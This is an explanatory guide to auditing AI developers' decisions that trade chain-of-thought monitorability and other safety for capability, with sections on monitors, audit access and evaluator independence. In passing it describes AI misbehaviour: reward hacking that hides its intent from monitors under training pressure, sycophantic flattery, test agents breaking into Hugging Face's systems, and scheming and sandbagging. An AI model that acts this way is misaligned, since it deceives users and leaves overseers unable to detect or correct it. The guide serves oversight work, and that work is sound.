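# How to audit AI development decisions that accept a safety cost for a capability gain

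## What is audited when a developer accepts a safety cost

An audit of a safety trade-off is a review of one decision in which an AI developer made a system less well protected or harder to oversee so that it would be more capable, cheaper to run or ready sooner. The auditor, who may work inside or outside the company, tries to find out whether the developer could have gained the same benefit more safely.

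A *safety cost* is a measurable loss of protection, or of the ability to detect danger, that results from a development decision. The *capability gain* is the better performance, lower running cost or earlier date that the decision brings in return. A reviewer has to distinguish these three kinds of gain, because a developer can often do without the last two by spending more or waiting longer, but neither is sure to improve performance. The *trade-off claim* is the developer's statement that it could not have had the gain without the safety cost. An *alternative* is another option the developer had at the time of the decision, including delay, a narrower release and paying more for the same result.

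A trade-off is *necessary* if no feasible alternative gives the gain, or nearly all of it, at a smaller safety cost. It is *avoidable* if such an alternative existed and the developer rejected it, left it untested or never listed it. An avoidable trade-off doesn't imply bad faith, since the team may not have thought of the better design.

### Chain of thought and monitorability

Many of these decisions affect the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model writes its intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Models write this text partly because of how they are built. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass data up through a fixed stack of layers (probably around 100 in the largest current models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*) and produce the next piece of text at the top. If a problem needs more steps than the stack has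 layers, the model writes out an intermediate result and takes it in again at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer therefore has to use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand its contents by default. On easier tasks models often write out their reasoning without needing to, which is a weaker basis for oversight. The text is also an incomplete record, and can look harmless while the harmful part of the reasoning takes place inside the layers.

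No staff could read all of this text as it appears, so developers use a second AI model, the monitor, to flag suspicious cases. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that companies, governments and outside organisations already use such monitors in training, testing and deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that a more capable monitor raises it and a model with more obscure reasoning lowers it. OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure monitorability, and in almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. A developer can therefore lose much of its protection without any change in the model's visible behaviour. Keeping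 a model easy to monitor may require extra compute or reduce its performance, which researchers call the monitorability tax.

### Four kinds of decision

Architecture decisions change the structure of the network itself. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes data through the same layers several times before producing text, so it can do more of its work before writing anything down. This is attractive because written language is a slow and narrow channel for intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues warned that a model that reasons internally in this way might not need to put any of its reasoning into words. The reported use of recurrent depth in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the architecture decision that has drawn the most attention. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some experts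 see it as a step towards opaque reasoning.

A developer can also lose monitorability through its training method, without changing the architecture. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Models sometimes earn the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking, and their chains of thought often show the intent openly. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a paper published by OpenAI, reports that penalising models for showing this intent produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the pressure was light. Too much pressure produced agents that still hacked rewards at a significant rate but no longer showed the intent in their chains of thought. The paper advised developers to accept the monitorability tax and keep strong pressure off the chain of thought.

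Developers have also applied such pressure by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, automated graders had access to the chains of thought in some of OpenAI's training runs, and the same thing happened in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three Anthropic models. OpenAI discovered its cases only when it built a system to scan earlier runs. Nobody weighs a loss against a gain in such an accident, so a trade-off arises only afterwards, if the developer knows of the exposure and chooses to ship the model without retraining it.

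The third kind of decision is to leave out a safeguard, which is easy to overlook because nothing gets built. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring beyond high-risk internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning to more of the activity in which its models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* puts the change in the context of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents under test had broken into the systems of a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence of dangerous hacking ability in an upcoming model. The wider monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and stricter security in the research environments brought significant costs and delays. Narrower monitoring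 had saved at least some of that money. An auditor would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI had earlier considered the wider monitoring and turned it down, or whether the question never came up.

Release decisions concern a finished model. In spring 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on sycophancy* that offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The hands-on testing did not explicitly check for sycophancy. Willison (2025) highlighted another admission in the post, that some expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway and rolled it back within days. An obvious alternative was to delay the release long enough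 to find out what the testers had noticed.

### System cards and safety cases

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. It is usually the first document an outside reviewer can get. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the card for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that monitorability had declined, though the model did better than its predecessor on several broader safety evaluations. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results in these cards and, if they deploy a model whose architecture lacks a monitorable chain of thought, to document their decision to proceed. The second request matters more for an audit because judging whether a decline in monitorability was avoidable requires knowing what else the developer could have built, as well as the test results.

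A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry has used the method formally since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases that begin only when a model is ready to deploy. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering choices made throughout their development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence. They think a safety case should start when managers consider a new architecture, including one that performs better but obscures the chain of thought. It should also record the remaining risk and who accepted it. OpenAI has moved some way towards this position. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required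 before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

### How this differs from a model test and a compliance check

Most outside scrutiny of AI systems focuses on how dangerous a model is. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks to see whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. Financial Express reported that the model completed a simulated attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result matters to anyone deciding whether to use the model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI could have built an equally capable model with a lower rate.

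A compliance check tests whether the developer followed the rules. Some rules are the company's own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Other rules come from governments, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company's practices correspond to Californian and European requirements. A reviewer can check each of these steps, but rules like these set a minimum, and two designs can both meet it even if one is much safer.

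The trade-off audit examines whether the developer had to accept the loss in safety, by comparing what the developer did with the alternatives it did not pursue. The trade-off may have been avoidable even if the model passed its danger tests and the developer followed every rule. Finding that the loss was necessary to gain the capability does not settle whether the capability was worth the loss.

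Auditing a developer's claim about a trade-off between safety and capability is a narrow part of what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The paper separates evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. Its proposed audits do both, and they cover how a company makes safety decisions as well as the models it produces, because risk also arises from governance and from systems that never reach the public. An auditor can try to verify a trade-off claim, but most of the evidence for it, such as the results of designs the company abandoned, is not public.

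### An invented example

A hypothetical company must choose between two designs for its next model. It has given both the same capability test, scored out of 100. It has also planted a set of bad actions in each model's work and counted how many the company's monitor caught.

| Design | Capability score | Planted bad actions caught | Planted bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95% | 5% |
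| B | 85 | 85% | 15% |

The company chose B. Its trade-off claim is that the five extra points of capability required the loss in monitoring.

Safety depends on how many bad actions the monitor misses, and that number triples from design A to design B, from 50 to 150 out of 1,000 planted actions. A company describing its own decision would naturally report this as a drop in detection from 95% to 85%, which sounds modest. Both descriptions are accurate, but a board that heard only about the drop in detection might well approve a decision it would have questioned if told that misses had tripled.

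B is more capable and A is easier to monitor, so neither design is better on both measures. To judge the company's claim, a reviewer needs the idea of a frontier. Every design the company could have built with the time and money available can be plotted on a chart, with capability on the horizontal axis and the share of bad actions caught on the vertical axis. A design is inferior if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The designs that remain once the inferior ones are removed form the frontier. The company has to give up some of one quality to get more of the other only when its design is on the frontier.

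The company is in effect claiming that B lies on this frontier, or so close to it that no other design would have kept nearly all of the gain with fewer misses. Two points cannot show that. They are consistent with A and B both being the best of their kind and the loss being unavoidable, but equally consistent with both being mediocre and a third design, C, matching B's capability score with far fewer misses. A and B establish only that capability rose and monitoring got worse when the company moved from one to the other.

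OpenAI's 2025 monitorability study is an example of a better attempt. The researchers trained a family of models that spanned two orders of magnitude in pretraining compute (the computing spent on the first and largest stage of training). They ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much a model writes before answering. They then plotted monitorability against average scores on science, mathematics and programming tests, and marked the most monitorable model at each level of capability. They found that a developer could generally replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort, and get more monitorability for a small loss of capability, if it paid for the extra computing. A comparison of two models could easily have missed this option. The result is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once and did not consider how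 long users would wait for an answer.

Even a chart with many points shows only the best designs that somebody has tried. Leaving measurement error aside, trying another design can move the known frontier only outward. A single good alternative is therefore enough to refute the claim that B's loss was necessary, while support for the claim builds slowly as a serious search fails to find one. The frontier also depends on the budget and the deadline. With three more months or twice the computing power, the invented company might have reached combinations it could not reach when it chose B, so delay and higher spending count as alternatives.

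The audit then runs as follows:

1. Agree who reviews the decision, what they can see and who can change their report.
2. Reconstruct the decision from documents written at the time.
3. Measure the safety cost and the capability gain.
4. Draw up the alternatives and find out who controls them.
5. Judge whether the trade-off was necessary or avoidable.
6. Test any argument that a competitor would have done the same anyway.
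7. Report the verdict to people who can act on it.

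## Agreeing who reviews, what they can see and who can change the report

Before the work starts, the reviewer and the developer have to agree on what the reviewer will examine, what access the reviewer will have, and who decides the final text of the published report. The reviewer should get these terms in writing, because a developer has less reason to broaden them once it has announced that outsiders are checking its work. The terms matter more in an audit of development decisions than in a model test, because only the developer has the records of the designs it abandoned.

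In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work temporarily inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. According to the blog thezvi, both promised employee-level access. The arrangements that followed differ on nearly every term, so they are a fair guide to what a reviewer can ask for and what a developer will resist.

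### The question

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, the reviewer examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the reviewer applies independent methods. A confirmatory assessment costs less and shows the reviewer more of the developer's reasoning, while a robustness assessment can catch errors in the developer's methods.

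Either kind can leave the trade-off claim untested. The invented company from the previous section could hire a reviewer to confirm that design B misses 15% of planted bad actions. The reviewer could check the company's records or plant a new set of actions, and report that the figure is right without testing whether the trade-off was necessary. The question in the agreement should be whether the trade-off was necessary, and it should name the decision, the gain and the loss. If the question is too narrow, the developer can cite a sound report in support of a claim the reviewer never examined.

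Developers tend to ask reviewers the narrower question of whether safety claims about a model hold up. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. A choice between two designs doesn't fit easily into that definition.

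The parties also have to decide how firmly to fix the scope. With a fixed scope, the developer knows which secrets are at stake and the reviewer can finish on time, but an open scope lets the reviewer follow unexpected leads. For a trade-off audit, it makes sense to fix which decision and period the audit covers, leave the methods to the reviewer, and name someone to rule on any refusal to hand over a document.

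### What the reviewer can see

The minimum access a developer can give reviewers is use of the finished model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had somewhat more access when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it two versions of the model, along with the raw chains of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. With this kind of access, a reviewer could measure how many bad actions a monitor misses in design B but would learn nothing about design A.

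Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, help the reviewer find the cause of a safety loss. If B was as easy to monitor as A early on and became harder to monitor only during reinforcement learning, the company may be blaming the architecture for a problem its training method caused. To check this, the reviewer needs the training data and source code. To find out whether a better design was available, the reviewer also needs the proposals, trial runs and test results for rejected designs, and the messages in which people argued about them.

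Developers have a reason to hold these back, since a competitor could learn a lot about their research from a list of abandoned designs. They can reduce the risk by having reviewers read the material on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols. METR set out a more generous standard in October 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR thought independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. Reviewers with that access could train a small version of an alternative that the developer never tried.

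A reviewer who is given all the material may still lack the time to read it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. They had two days on site at first, and six in total after two further invitations. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

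In a trade-off audit, the reviewer should first ask for an index of every trial conducted in the period under review. A reviewer who has seen four of nine designs, and doesn't know about the other five, will write a confident report that omits them.

### Who the reviewer can talk to

Documents usually record the options that reached a meeting, but an engineer may remember one that didn't, or know that a colleague dropped a promising design because a deadline was near. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the general point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell outside researchers what they are missing.

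The developer can choose the interviewees, the reviewer can choose them, or any employee can be free to approach the reviewer in confidence. If the developer chooses, it can protect its secrets and its staff's time and send people who know the subject, but it can also leave out those who argued for the rejected design. The reviewer can guard against this by choosing people from the organisation chart and people who wrote internal documents, including those who have since left. It is a warning sign if the finished report lists exactly the same alternatives as the developer did.

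The choice of reviewers raises the same problem. A developer may reasonably run security checks on anyone who will handle its models. But a right to reject reviewers without giving a reason is harder to defend, because the developer can use it to exclude its critics.

### Who pays, and what other business the reviewer has

A developer can pay for months of skilled work, but a reviewer it pays may hope for another contract. Unpaid reviewers have no fee to lose, but they have to raise money elsewhere and still need the developer's goodwill to get access again. A common fund or a public body could pay reviewers without giving the developer financial influence over them, provided the developer has no say in who gets the money.

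An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the fee for the evaluation. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, and Accenture seems not to meet that condition.

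Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Neither resolves the objection about the joint business, but if the pilots go ahead, readers could at least compare Accenture's findings with the nonprofits' findings.

Anthropic describes broad access for its evaluators, who are to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An evaluator with this access could probably find out which designs Anthropic rejected, if it includes records of past experiments. Accenture may therefore be better able to identify those designs than some reviewers with fewer commercial ties, but it may also have a stronger motive not to dwell on them.

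Conflicts of interest rarely show in the text of a report, but they lead readers to discount a favourable verdict even if it is correct. The agreement should therefore require the reviewer to publish all fees, free computing, shareholdings and joint projects. It should also cover people who move between the two organisations. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, a term that normally means a wait before someone may move from one organisation to the other.

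### Who can change the report

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. It had more control over its later assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for which it was not paid. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

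Developers have to protect confidential material, and they can correct factual mistakes that an outsider would miss. But if they have a general right to approve the report, readers can't tell whether a report without criticism never had any or had it edited out. A better clause lists the grounds on which the developer may remove text and gives the reviewer the final decision on everything else.

Redaction is particularly difficult in a trade-off audit because the best evidence that a loss was avoidable is a description of the better design, which the developer is likely to consider a trade secret. The two sides can agree beforehand on wording that reports the finding and leaves out the design. For example, the reviewer of the invented company might write that an alternative existed which kept at least four of the five extra points and missed fewer than 8% of the planted actions. This would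 let the public judge the decision while revealing little to competitors.

A reviewer should insist most firmly on the right to say what they could not check. Granting this right does not require the developer to reveal any secrets. Without it, a reviewer who saw no records of other designs may write that they "found no better alternative", and most readers would take this to mean that the reviewer had looked for one.

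### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

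Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most ambitious of the four projects. Six people from Apollo are to work within OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
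- Strong evaluations and red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

If Apollo finds that the last claim is false, it will have found the kind of safety cost that concerns a trade-off auditor. But it could not tell whether OpenAI might have avoided that cost without results from the models OpenAI decided against. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning traces and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility,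 but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. A record of a rejected architecture could easily count as intellectual property.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It also has the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo has better publication terms than METR had in June.

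The rule on employees' statements is stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is useful because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But suppose an engineer at the invented company tells the reviewer that a third design matched B's score in a small trial and missed far fewer bad actions. Under Apollo's rule, the reviewer would need either the company's confirmation or the log of that trial to publish this. If the agreement doesn't cover logs of abandoned trials, the reviewer could publish the finding only with the company's confirmation. If the company refused, the public would learn only that it had declined to confirm something, which is a useful warning but doesn't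 establish that the safety loss was avoidable.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell the company before the conversation becomes substantive. Someone who thinks the company turned down a safer design therefore can't raise it with Apollo in confidence.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run, using a sample of checkpoints, training and evaluation records, and misalignment monitoring records. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's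 monitors but have not settled its scope. A reviewer can learn a great deal about what went wrong in one run by studying it in depth, but would need records from outside the run to compare it with another way of training the model.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also plan a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how evaluation results inform release decisions. The follow-on assessment is the only part of the four projects that deals directly with how OpenAI makes decisions. Transluce might therefore see some rejected options, such as delaying a release, but probably no rejected designs.

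Goodfire will use its interpretability tools, which analyse what happens inside a model, to monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct undesired behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, but also passes on a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for over $5 billion, which suggests some independence. An interpretability team could still help a trade-off auditor, because it might show whether a model does reasoning that never appears in its chain of thought.

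The payment terms below come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), which also reports that METR and Transluce may accept computing or API credits. The last column is an inference from the announced terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Does OpenAI pay? | Closest view of a rejected alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Covert subversion by models | Yes | Training intervention records |
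| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | No | Earlier checkpoints of the same run |
| Transluce | Alignment evaluations | No | Release decisions, if the 2027 follow-on takes place |
| Goodfire | The inside of models during training | Yes | Training runs under observation |

### The objection that this is not employee-level access

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Von Arx said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. For a trade-off audit, the lack of Slack access might be the most serious gap, because engineers often drop an idea in a few messages and no formal document mentions it again. thezvi welcomed the programme as a first step but also complained that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI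 follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whose names come first on the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, made similar criticisms. OpenAI had recently fired both, along with a third safety researcher. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni said that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. Both have obvious reasons to be critical of OpenAI, but Korbak had also been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such access works in practice.

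OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request statements about what they have learned informally. Infobae reports that a safety committee that oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation will see the full reports and may talk to the assessors directly. A finding that OpenAI removes from the public version could therefore still reach people with authority over the company.

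The argument soon moved from the terms to their interpretation. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An outsider can't tell which side has read the agreement correctly, but a reviewer can make such disputes less likely by attaching to the agreement a list of the models, training stages and dates in scope. A deadline for ruling on disagreements would also help, because a month-long argument over access would use up a quarter of a four-month project.

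### An outside review without inside access

The external review of a Google DeepMind safety case took place under almost the opposite conditions. DeepMind had argued publicly that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined that argument using a method from established safety engineering. Six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four months of one person's work in total.

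The reviewers had the published safety case, DeepMind's general safety framework and the model card (a short public description of the model). DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Because the reviewers relied on public documents, they could examine anything in them and had no confidential evidence to remove from their paper, but they had no way to find out what the documents omitted.

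The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The danger of a mistake would differ greatly between the two.

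The reviewers then disputed a central premise, that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. They cited two cases in which nobody had to hide anything: the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and the software error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, whereas Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold. Because both were accidents, they are evidence against the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, but they don't show how likely a scheming model would be to cause it.

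The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but weak support for the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two judgments on situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and the circumstances it is in. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

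Much of Barrett and colleagues' advice carries over to a trade-off audit. They recommend that reviewers find out which decision a safety case supports and analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis. To avoid groupthink, team members should work individually before comparing notes. An auditor can likewise list plausible alternative designs before reading the company's list. If a developer has to keep some evidence confidential, Barrett and colleagues want it to state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. They also wrote that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early on and asked for the missing analysis instead of reconstructing it themselves.

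In this review, the team couldn't tell whether the safety case had influenced the deployment decision, and had no way to find out which alternatives DeepMind had considered and rejected. But it found serious gaps in the argument without negotiating access. A reviewer who is refused access by a developer can look for gaps in a published trade-off claim in the same way.

### What the White House Accord and state bills add

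Most of the access described so far depends on the developer's consent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a reviewer can cite it in a negotiation but can't force a company to open its files. OpenAI presented its November agreements partly as a way of meeting the accord, under which it said it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". An assessor can complete such an assessment by testing whether the existing controls work, without asking whether the company rejected a design that would have needed fewer of them.

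State legislation may also give reviewers rights that a developer can't withdraw. Relevant measures include SB 315 in Illinois, and SB 813 and AB 1405 in California. A reviewer who wants to rely on any of them should check its current status and final wording, since legislators often amend auditing provisions before a vote. The reviewer should look at whether the text gives the auditor a right to documents or only requires the developer to hire an auditor, whether it bars other business between the two, and what the audit has to cover. If a statute requires only a check that the developer followed its own published safety policy, the auditor may have no legal claim to the records of a rejected design and would have to secure access to them in the contract.

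## Reconstructing the decision: what was decided, when, by whom and on what evidence

Developers tend to defend a decision in general terms, such as "we judged the risk acceptable". That is of little use to an auditor, because it addresses the level of risk and not whether a safer design would have done the same job. Once the auditor and developer have agreed on the terms of the audit, the auditor's next job is to turn the defence into a claim that could be shown to be false.

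For the invented company, the claim might read: "On 12 March the head of research chose design B over design A. She accepted a rise in missed bad actions from 5% to 15% to gain five points on the capability test, because no other design, budget or schedule available to the company that day would have gained nearly as many points with fewer misses."

The reviewer can check the figures against test reports, and the date and decision-maker against meeting minutes. Checking the last clause requires a search for alternatives. If the company answers that "leadership" decided "over the spring", it's worth pressing for a name and a day, because some options available in March may have been gone by May.

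If a company refuses to be this specific, the reviewer can write out the claim from the company's public statements and ask the company to correct it. If the company makes corrections, it has committed itself to a precise claim. If it doesn't reply, it will have a harder time complaining later that the reviewer tested the wrong claim.

OpenAI's decision to widen its monitoring in August 2026 shows how much an outsider can reconstruct. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. It then extended a monitoring rule to all use of Astra with tools, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. From this report and the estimate of 20% extra computing, an outsider can learn the date, the reason, the scope and the computing required, but not who made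 the decision or which stricter or less compute-intensive versions they considered. Companies are happy to describe decisions like this one, which use more resources to increase safety, so an outsider should expect less detail about a decision that reduces safety.

### A one-page decision record

A decision record consists of the documents written at the time that show what was decided, by whom, on what evidence and against which alternatives. Few companies have all of this on one page, so the reviewer usually has to assemble it. A company can fill in the form below on the day it decides, or a reviewer can use it to reconstruct the decision a year later. The third column matters most in a reconstruction because it separates what people wrote at the time from what they say now.

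| Field | Entry for designs A and B | Document from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Build the next model on design B and stop work on A | Minutes, 12 March |
| Decided by | Head of research; the chief executive could have overruled her | Minutes, 12 March |
| Last date to change course cheaply | 2 April, start of the main training run | Computing schedule |
| Safety cost | Missed planted actions rise from 5% to 15% | Test report, 5 March |
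| Capability gain | Score rises from 80 to 85; no saving of money or time claimed | Test report, 3 March |
| Trade-off claim | No other option gives nearly all of the gain with fewer misses | None before a board paper of 20 June |
| Alternatives considered | Keep design A | Minutes, 12 March |
| Alternatives raised elsewhere | Three more months of work on A; a larger trial of a third design, C | Budget request, 24 February, refused |
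| Dissent and reply | Head of monitoring asked to repeat the monitoring test; no reply found | Message, 10 March |
| Main assumption | The monitor catches real bad actions as often as planted ones | None |
| When to reopen the decision | If misses exceed 20% in later tests | Minutes, 12 March |

The minutes name a decision-maker, mention an alternative and set a condition for reopening the decision, which would have satisfied many readers. But the budget request shows that someone had proposed two other options less than three weeks earlier, and the trade-off claim first appears eleven weeks after the main training run began. Neither fact proves that the loss was avoidable, but the reviewer can use both to decide what to investigate next.

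The last date to change course should have its own line in the record because a development decision is often spread over months. An engineer proposes a design, a team tries it at small scale, a manager books the computing and an executive approves the release. By the time of the release, the company may be right that it would be too expensive to return to a design it abandoned in March, but that does not explain why it abandoned the design. A reviewer who treats the release date as the decision date will consider only the alternatives that remained by then, which may not include the best ones.

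### What developers have to write down

The closest thing to a compulsory decision record is the Model Report under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that have signed the code, including OpenAI, must submit one to the EU's AI Office by the time a model goes on the market. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report covers evaluations, mitigations and external evaluators' reports, and includes five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. A reviewer could use the samples to check how the company arrived at its figures. But as TNW points out, when a model stops putting its reasoning into text, a reviewer can inspect only its inputs and outputs.

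OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to meet the code, that it documents why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Neither the framework nor TNW's account mentions a duty to record rejected alternatives, so on this reading a company could fully justify design B without naming design A. A reviewer holding a developer to the code should quote the code itself, because a company's summary is its own interpretation of its duties.

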